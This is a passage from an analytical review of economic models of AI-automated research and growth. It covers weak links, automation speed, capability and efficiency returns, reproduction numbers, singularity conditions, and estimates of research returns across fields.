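Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next in the series.

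When σ is below 1, the gain from infinite productivity at some tasks depends on how much the economy spends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put software at about 2% of US output. Infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They also calculate that if AI did half of all paid work, worth about a third of output, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. Both calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so they leave out whatever the displaced workers would produce elsewhere and any discoveries the AI would make.

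Their history of American business is better evidence. By their count, machines did 33% of its tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not accelerate. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, but most of the productivity growth came from automating more tasks. If machines had kept improving but no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

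The automated share is itself a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each task was in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the estimated advantage of machines in the business sector almost disappears. The 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1, and at σ = 0.5 the lost growth exceeds actual growth.

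Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting machines take over research as well as production. If automation continues its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be under steady growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income goes to infinity before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones updates the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 to 13% and concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

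So the sceptical model does contain an explosion. Whether it happens depends on a loop gain that has to exceed 1, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. In the case where the human-only share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the loop gain is approximately

(0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here x is the rate at which the human-only share initially shrinks each year, 0.5% is how fast people get better at their own tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. In the historical scenario, x is 1.7% and the loop gain is about 1 (0.95 in the full calculation). In the computer scenario, x is 4% and the loop gain is about 2. The loop gain depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks, and the 81% of tasks that machines already do doesn't appear in the formula.

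The historical scenario is also much closer to an explosion than you would expect from its modest growth figures. With a loop gain of 0.95, the economy takes a very long time to settle at its long-run growth rate of 19% a year.

### How fast automation has to be

This agrees with the bottleneck extension of Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth also depends on how fast AI takes over new tasks.

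The simplest version of that speed condition follows from the ceiling on output above. With a fixed number of people whose own productivity stays the same, the ceiling rises by x/(1−σ) per cent a year if the human-only share shrinks by x per cent a year. A feedback loop that would otherwise make output grow at a rate g can keep doing so only if

x ≥ (1−σ)g

At σ = 0.5, sustained growth of 20% a year requires the human-only share to shrink by a tenth every year, for example from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%. A constant x allows only constant growth in the long run. For the growth rate to keep rising, the human-only share has to shrink ever faster, which could happen if better AI takes over tasks more quickly. Full automation removes the ceiling.

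The dispute is therefore mostly about how long some tasks will still need people. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on their model, argues that σ hardly matters once the weak links no longer involve human labour. It predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The timing is a guess, but the argument is sound, because a necessary task holds output back only if its supply grows slowly, and people are the one input that an economy can't manufacture. Other scarce inputs, such as energy, could still become weak links later.

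Most AI research tasks happen on a computer, so the human-only share could shrink much faster there than in the economy as a whole, which includes more hands-on work such as teaching kindergarten and installing wiring.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the theory of complementary tasks to AI research, holding the research staff and the stock of chips fixed. The model separates capability from efficiency, two kinds of progress that the idea production function merges. Capability, φ, is the share of research work, measured in hours, that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of that work done per unit of computing power.

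Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, so doing better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency. AI becomes more capable only when it takes on work that previously needed a person. Merging the two kinds of progress has the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

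The next table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61 and a staff of 100. Each column assumes the chips can do the work of a given number of researchers, which depends on efficiency. The entries give total research output, measured in researchers.

| Share of work AI can do (φ) | Chips do the work of 300 | Chips do the work of 3,000 | Chips do the work of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 500 | 568 |
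| 75% | 400 | 1,540 | 2,780 |
| 90% | 400 | 2,810 | 12,800 |
| 99% | 400 | 3,100 | 29,800 |

If AI can do only half the work, a hundredfold gain in efficiency raises research output from 315 to just 568, because humans still have to do the other half. If the chips can do the work of only 300 researchers, output stops rising at 75% capability, as in the earlier example. Improving both capability and efficiency raises output from 315 to 29,800.

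In the long run, each of these limits rises at its own pace as AI technology A improves. Efficiency grows as A^η, so the amount of work that fixed chips can do also grows as A^η. The human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ), so by the ceiling formula, the limit set by human tasks rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research input R follows whichever of the two limits rises more slowly. Substituting each limit into the growth rate δR^λA^(−β) gives a growth rate proportional to

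- A^(λη−β) when computing power is the limit;
- A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β) when human tasks are the limit.

Growth accelerates only if both exponents are above zero, which requires

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but progress slows to whatever pace the human-only tasks allow. Progress also slows if only capability improves fast enough. AI can then do more and more tasks, but it has to do them all on the same chips, so the number of automated researchers stays nearly constant while ideas get harder to find.

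The efficiency condition is the usual requirement that the return to research exceed 1, applied to the supply of AI labour. The capability condition is stricter the more tasks depend on one another. At σ = 0, λμ must exceed β, at σ = 0.61 it must exceed only 39% of β, and at σ = 1 or above the condition always holds. Closure would remove the capability condition but leave the efficiency condition unchanged.

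### From time horizons to an automated share

Anthropic has catalogued its own research tasks but publishes only totals, so Tadepalli infers the speed of automation from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. The evaluation organisation METR measures it on a set of software and research tasks. Turning a horizon into an automated share takes four assumptions:

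- Length is the only thing that makes a task hard.
- AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes a person.
- Above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail.

The human-only share 1−φ is then proportional to h^(−k), where h is the horizon. Tadepalli estimates a tail index k of 1.31 from METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so AI takes over about 60% of the work that was still human-only.

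Suppose the horizon is four hours. In METR's data, 74% of working hours are in longer tasks, so φ is 26%. When the horizon doubles to eight hours, the human-only share falls to 40% of 74%, or 30%, and φ rises to 70%. After a second doubling, to 16 hours, the human-only share is 12% and φ is 88%. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the two doublings would take less than nine months.

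That is a very fast takeover, and every assumption behind it is open to question. Length is a poor guide to difficulty for some research tasks. An AI that can write code for days may still fail at choosing a research direction, even if that choice takes a person only an afternoon. METR's tasks also tend to have a clear goal and automatic scoring. METR checks each task for 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task scores 3.2 out of 16.

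The sharp cut-off cannot be right either, since an AI fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. Tadepalli answers that the horizon for 80% success has doubled as fast as the one for 50%, and the two conditions depend only on that speed. A stricter standard of success would therefore leave the conditions unchanged, but it would change the levels in the example, with φ starting below 26%.

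Counting by hours gives a short decision little weight, even if it holds up a month of work. In the model, the whole research staff also moves onto the few remaining human tasks as φ approaches 100%. A hundred people can't make one decision a hundred times as fast, so the real limit probably rises more slowly than the formula implies.

The tail index is the least certain part. It comes from 15 tasks, none longer than 18.5 hours, although research projects can last for months. Leaving out the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is, which raises k. The fit is rough even within the data, where tasks of more than eight hours account for 37% of METR's hours, not 30%. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards instead of four gives k = 0.52, the low end of Tadepalli's range. The high end, 1.87, comes from a study in which researchers asked open-source programmers for tasks of at most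 two hours.

Another dataset, GDPval, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the longest task takes 605 hours. Its tail index is 1.34, but that weights every task equally rather than by hours. In an exact Pareto tail, weighting by hours lowers the index by 1, so the comparable figure is about 0.34, below Tadepalli's entire range. These occupations are far from AI research, but GDPval is the only one of the three datasets with projects that last for weeks. The table repeats the two doublings from the same start, φ = 26%, for each value of k.

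| Tail index k | Human-only work automated per doubling | φ after one doubling | φ after two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 21% | 42% | 54% |
| 0.52 | 30% | 48% | 64% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 80% | 94% |

### How close the two conditions are

Nobody can measure η, μ and β separately, because A has no natural unit. Tadepalli gets around this with ratios of growth rates. If technology grew at a steady rate in recent years, growing research input must have just offset rising difficulty. The two conditions then become

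efficiency return = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research staff) > 1

capability return = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1−σ) × growth of research staff) > 1

Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are about 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, 1.07, is the efficiency return. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

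For capability, the horizon grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which a test of the software loop has to exclude. Multiplying 1.93 by 0.46 and by the tail index of 1.31 gives 1.16, so the human-only share shrinks by about 69% a year. With σ = 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

This is why weak links look much less important here than in Jones and Tonetti's economy, where the human-only share shrinks by 1.7% a year, or 4% in the fast scenario. The value of σ explains little of the difference, since Tadepalli's capability return would still be 1.9 with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, and about 1.35 even at σ = 0. The tail index matters more, because with the GDPval figure of 0.34 the capability return falls to 0.9 and the condition fails. The apparent safety margin therefore depends heavily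 on those 15 long tasks.

To see how uncertain the results are, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from ranges based on published estimates.

| | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Median of the draws | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of draws above 1 | 56% | 85% |

The median capability return is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ lie mostly below their central values. Capability and efficiency are both sufficient in 49% of draws, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle because it has the lower return in 80% of draws.

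The 49% is the share of combinations that pass the test if the model is true and the inputs have the ranges that Tadepalli chose, not the probability that AI progress will accelerate by itself. Different reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data describe past AI development and don't all cover the same period. The data on research staff growth are mostly from late 2022 onwards, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

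Of the six inputs, efficiency progress matters most, and estimates of it vary by a factor of more than ten. Tadepalli's central figure is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on a study of the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance. Using that study alone would put the efficiency return at 1.36. Using another of the four, which includes only improvements that help models of every size equally, would put it at 0.10. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

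The model also leaves out some effects that could change the answer. It would count an AI with better judgement about research directions than any person only as more efficient at that task, so it may miss an acceleration driven by superhuman judgement. It also uses chips only to run AI researchers, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, either of which could become a bottleneck. Even a small bottleneck could prevent acceleration, because at the central estimate a reduction of about 6% in the efficiency return is enough to do so.

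## Whether the crossing would be sudden, visible or lasting

Tadepalli's central estimate puts the software loop very near the threshold. Whether anyone would notice a crossing depends on how the loop behaves near that threshold. Burtsev's model is the most useful for this question because it includes the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev measures AI's research capability, x, by how cheaply it completes a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so x rises by about 0.7 each time the cost halves. The reproduction number is R = χa/σ (this R is not the research input of the idea production function). When the cost falls by 1%, research productivity could rise by a% (the recursive gain). A fraction χ of that gain survives the development process, and harder problems reduce productivity by σ% (the hardening).

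Suppose a = 1, χ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5. A 1% fall in cost then makes research 0.6% more productive because AI improves, and 0.5% less productive because problems get harder. R is 1.2, so research speeds up slightly. If χ fell to 0.4, R would be 0.8 and research would slow down. Because x is logarithmic, its speed is a growth rate, so R above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

More money or researchers would not change R in the basic model. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, but problems also get harder twice as fast. Each 1% improvement still adds 0.6% and takes away 0.5%. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether R is above or below 1. In practice, extra computing power could raise R indirectly, for instance by letting a company test more of its AI's ideas.

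### Why the crossing is smooth

If a lucky discovery puts AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, harder problems then slow its progress and shrink the lead. One development cycle later, the better AI also speeds up research, which increases the lead. Both effects are proportional to the size of the lead, and R is the ratio of the speedup to the slowdown.

At R = 1 the two effects cancel, so the lead stays the same. At R = 1.01 the growth effect is only 1% stronger than the shrinking effect, so the lead grows very slowly. As R rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lead's growth rate rises smoothly from just below zero to just above it.

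The table shows how large a lead that starts at 1 would be after one year, calculated from Burtsev's equation with a half-year cycle. In the second column, research moves fast enough that harder problems alone would wipe out 63% of the lead in a year.

| R | Moderate pace of research | Ten times that pace | Limit for ever faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
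| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.70 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The last column exists because each cycle takes a fixed time τ and can multiply a lead by at most R, so the lead can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a half-year cycle, the limit is 1.39 per year, or one doubling every half year. Hiring more researchers brings a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a higher R or a shorter cycle can raise it.

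The crossing would be very hard to see near the threshold. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the cost of research tasks falls tenfold. If we ignore the delay, AI progress ends up about 12% faster if R is 1.1 and about 11% slower if R is 0.9. A company that doubled its research effort over the same period would hide either effect. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve can't show whether the crossing has happened, and that researchers would have to estimate the gain and the hardening over several development cycles.

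### Laboratories that cross together

The crossing is even harder to detect when it depends on several laboratories. In the earlier example, two laboratories with internal values of 0.7 and transfers of 0.4 crossed together, with a combined value of 1.1. The next table shows what happens after a discovery puts the first laboratory one unit ahead of its previous course.

| Cycles since the discovery | Lead of the first laboratory | Lead of the second | Combined lead |
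|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

The first laboratory's lead shrinks for two cycles and takes eight to recover, although the combined lead grows by 10% in every cycle. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts the values into a matrix and uses its dominant eigenvalue, the same test as in the innovation networks.

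The transfer has to go both ways. If the second laboratory learns from the first but keeps its own discoveries secret, the eigenvalue stays at 0.7. When many laboratories learn from one another, weak links are enough. Ten laboratories with internal values of 0.7 cross the threshold if each gains slightly more than 0.03 from each of the others. This calculation adds up all the gains, but laboratories often make the same discovery independently, so the real transfers would be smaller.

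Burtsev also simulates different forms of competition. An open group of laboratories that puts in 20% less effort than the reference case reaches the model's threshold for superintelligence after 12.6 years. Rival blocs that put in 20% more effort take 13.4 years, and closed laboratories with the reference effort take 16.5. The three simulations also differ in cycle length and internal feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of openness. They do show that a race can increase effort without strengthening the feedback loop.

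### From 72 years to less than half a year

Burtsev's main scenarios place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at x = 0.5 on the capability scale and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning far better performance, at x = 0.8. The field can never pass x = 1. The scenarios all have a half-year cycle and differ only in the recursive gain a. The table's peak values of R follow from the model's formula.

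| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and none of the dates is a forecast. The 24 years in the first row come from expert surveys with median dates of 2047 and 2050, and the half-year cycle is a plausible guess. Nobody has measured the recursive gain, how steeply research difficulty rises near the frontier, or how quickly χ rises as AI improves.

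In the table, the gap shrinks smoothly as a increases, including where the peak of R passes the threshold of 1. In the "smooth scaling" scenario, R never gets near 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the third scenario, R is above 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI. By the time AGI arrives, AI has made research about three and a half times as productive, and most of that gain would have come even if R had peaked just below 1.

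The last row warrants some scepticism. Its gap of 0.45 years is shorter than the half-year cycle, so the research that leads from AGI to superintelligence is assisted only by pre-AGI systems. This is possible in the model because capability rises continuously and only its effect on research is delayed. A real laboratory would have to train the new systems first.

Limited hardware could also lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. In a variant of the third scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by 28% a year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, hardware never delays progress. If it is only twice what AGI needs, the remaining fiftyfold increase takes about 16 years, longer than the 12-year gap in the original scenario. If the supply instead kept doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022,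 the same increase would take a little over three years.

### When growth can reach infinity

Even the fastest of these scenarios stays finite. Ord proves exactly when a loop that improves in separate steps has a singularity. It needs two things:

- The lengths of all the cycles, added together, come to a finite time.
- The gains from all the cycles, added together, exceed every limit.

Large gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that don't get shorter, or vice versa. Suppose every cycle takes half a year, and in each one the capability A increases by its own square. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion after three years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. If a continuous equation replaced the steps, A would reach infinity after half a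 year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

Ord uses an example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, to show what happens if the cycles keep getting shorter. In it, AI researchers run on the same computers they are working to make faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the model has a singularity. The model would still have a singularity if each cycle only added 1 to A, as long as the cycles kept halving in length.

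The halving would have to stop eventually. If no cycle can be shorter than a week, it stops after seven doublings, a little before the four years are up. From then on speed doubles every week, which is very fast but only exponential. Ord considers this sequence plausible for AI research in general, with the growth rate climbing while automation shortens the cycles, levelling off when they can't get any shorter, and falling as AI approaches some ceiling. The acceleration would then be temporary even if the ceiling were very far away.

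Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because both conditions depend on all later cycles. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it looks explosive. A measure can also go to infinity when nothing dramatic happens. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 95% and then to 100%, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 20 to infinity. METR's time horizon has a similar flaw, since perfect reliability on a narrow set of tasks would make it infinite. Ord suggests that companies report their cycle times, which would at least show whether the cycles are getting shorter.

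### Two kinds of delay

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the three months of training each new model needs would slow the loop's acceleration only a little. If software efficiency has to double five times before research runs twice as fast, as in the earlier example with r = 1.5, a company can make the whole cycle twice as fast by using a sixth doubling to halve its training time instead of improving the model. In that example, the singularity moves from 93 months to about 110.

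The delay matters more if automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, efficiency initially doubles about every five weeks. Without retraining, the singularity comes after 5 months. It comes after 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. All these calculations let training runs shrink towards zero, so Ord's objection applies to their endpoints. The calculations are more useful for estimating how much retraining slows the early stages.

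Another delay arises because some research has to wait for the results of earlier work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Adding more engineers can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one round of changes before building on it. AI experiments also contain steps that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating one another's work. Standard growth models include some duplication, but they still allow arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers.

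Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research labour can be useful at one time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

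Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Replacing human researchers with them could therefore raise the ceiling sharply once, and an observer might mistake that jump for the start of an explosion. Trammell proposes giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find out when adding more agents stops helping.

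### How a surge ends, and how it can restart

In Burtsev's model, every period of amplification ends because research gets harder without limit as x approaches the frontier. In the main scenarios, σ equals 2 divided by the remaining distance. If the realised gain χa stays at 6, R starts at 3, falls to 1 when two thirds of the distance has been covered, and reaches 0.3 at nine tenths. The system keeps its progress, but new gains no longer amplify.

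A new paradigm, such as a different model architecture or training method, can restart the process by moving the frontier outwards. If the frontier moves from 1 to 2 just as R has fallen to 1, the remaining distance quadruples, so R jumps to 4 and a second surge begins. AI progress could consist of several such surges with slower periods between them.

This model assumes rather than shows that each surge ends. In the idea production function, each doubling of technology makes the next one harder by the same factor, so σ is constant and the acceleration never ends if r is above 1. The two models could fit the same early data equally well, because they differ only near the frontier, and nobody knows where that is.

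A surge can also end well before progress reaches any general limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that occur when AI improves only some parts of model training. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of ten. Total computation falls by 45%, but the improved process now accounts for only 9% of it. Each further 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.09%, down from 0.5%, which weakens its contribution to the feedback loop by more than four fifths. Some components also have little room to improve. If the programs that control the chips already use 50% of the chips' capacity, better programs can at most double efficiency.

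Outsiders might not notice a surge of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at optimising code, where results are easy to check, without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check. The loop would then accelerate inside AI companies, but economic output would not. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues make visibility into automated AI research their first priority.

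In a note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. It lists shortages of data and computing power, and overly narrow capabilities, as reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Is it a phase transition?

The term "phase transition" fits closure and acceleration in different ways. Closure can be a real jump, as in the polymer networks and Jain and Krishna's model. A research pipeline likewise goes from open to closed when AI learns to do the last essential task that required a human.

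Acceleration begins smoothly in the idea production function, the innovation networks and the models of Tadepalli and Burtsev. This is more like a magnet gradually losing its magnetism as it warms than like ice melting. Physical systems often recover slowly from disturbances near such a point, and the same happens here. At the moderate pace of research in the table above, a one-off research lead shrinks by 32% in a year when R is 0.5 but by only 7% when R is 0.9. How long such a lead lasts could therefore give an earlier warning than the speed of progress.

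The acceleration is temporary if there is a finite frontier, a growth spurt or a minimum cycle time. The crossing back below the threshold can be as smooth as the crossing above it.

Even with a smooth threshold, however, the change could be sudden, because R can rise abruptly if a company removes its last major bottleneck in a single step. Suppose human review lets through only 30% of the potential gains from AI, and R is 0.6. If an automated reviewer raises that share to 90%, R jumps to 1.8 without being close to 1 in between. With a half-year cycle, leads that used to fade could then more than triple in a year.

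## What the history of research says about the strength of the loop

Whether the software loop is above or below its threshold depends on the return to research, r, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast the research behind it grew.

### How to estimate r

If technology grows at a steady rate, growing research input must exactly offset rising difficulty. In the idea production function, this means that

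r = λ/β = (growth of technology) / (growth of research input)

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They use logarithmic growth rates, in which a yearly tripling counts as 1.1. OpenAI's computing power grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. Computing power accounts for about 67% of research spending, so research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. The efficiency of training language models grew at 1.1, which gives a return of 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. If staff were the only input, the same data would give 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, so the choice of input alone moves the return from below the threshold of 1 to above it.

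The ratio is also too high if progress is slowing down and too low if progress is speeding up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind in computer chess. They studied the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and measured research input by the number of test runs on the project's shared platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. But when they fitted the whole equation to 255 data points, they got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and a return of only 0.83. With those exponents, the growth rate of efficiency would have been falling by about 17% a year, so the simple ratio, which is valid only under steady growth, did not apply.

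The chess result is based on a count of experiments rather than researchers, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the computers available for testing.

### Chips and the wider economy

The best-known estimates outside software come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which compares research effort with progress in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they estimated β at 3.1, assuming λ = 1, so r is about 0.32. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year, while research input grew by more than 5% a year.

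Chips are at the other extreme, with a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a logarithmic growth rate of 35% a year. A β of 0.2 means research input grew by only about 7% a year over the same period.

The low β for chips is disputed because it depends on which research is counted as input. Chips also benefited from work in other fields, and when a field is young, a narrow measure of input can grow much faster than a broad one. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Guzey and others, who argue that the findings do not hold under reasonable changes to the input measure, especially for Moore's law. If the relevant research had grown by 20% a year, β would be 0.58, and the 13% automation threshold in the innovation-network model would rise to about 24%.

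Bloom and colleagues knew about the problem. They left out the falling price of light because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a single series covering all that research.

The economy-wide estimate also has a statistical problem. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.97. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). This doesn't make it likely that research is useless, but belief in the formula has to rest on something other than these data.

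### Estimates for software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared efficiency gains in several areas of software with the growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for instance, the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies an r above 1.

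The next table compares their range with other estimates, several of which Tadepalli collects. For the four fields listed below chess, Erdil and colleagues counted authors, while Ho and Whitfill counted papers.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
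| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The results from 2020 and 2024 are dated, and even the 2025 estimates use data from a time when people did nearly all the research.

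Most of the ranges include 1, partly because efficiency and research effort have both grown quickly and at similar rates, so a modest error in either can push the ratio across the threshold. The data are also sparse. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress for each field. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r, centred on 1, and in all four fields their central estimate lies between 1 and the simple ratio. For linear programming, the ratio is 1.51 and the estimate is 1.08.

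Ideas that cross between fields add another error. For example, language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network. Researchers first developed these largely for computer vision, so a count of language papers misses that work. Ho and Whitfill think a measure that included academic research would probably grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate of r.

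They also doubt that the equation applies to automated research. Economists developed it for research input that grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply input by orders of magnitude within a few years. A more precise estimate of the past r would not solve this problem.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

The values of r in the table all assume that research inputs can grow together. In a software loop the computing power for experiments is fixed, so r must be multiplied by labour's share of the return. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07.

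This correction uses the Cobb–Douglas rule, under which more labour can always make up for missing experiments to some extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily the two replace each other in practice. The answer changes the condition for acceleration, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power:

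- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for experiments, and λ only has to exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight of labour has to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, and sustained acceleration needs a negative β.

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

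The estimate of σ uses the choices that four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily swap one for the other, a 1% change in their relative price should shift its mix of inputs by more than 1%. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, so computing power and labour looked like good substitutes.

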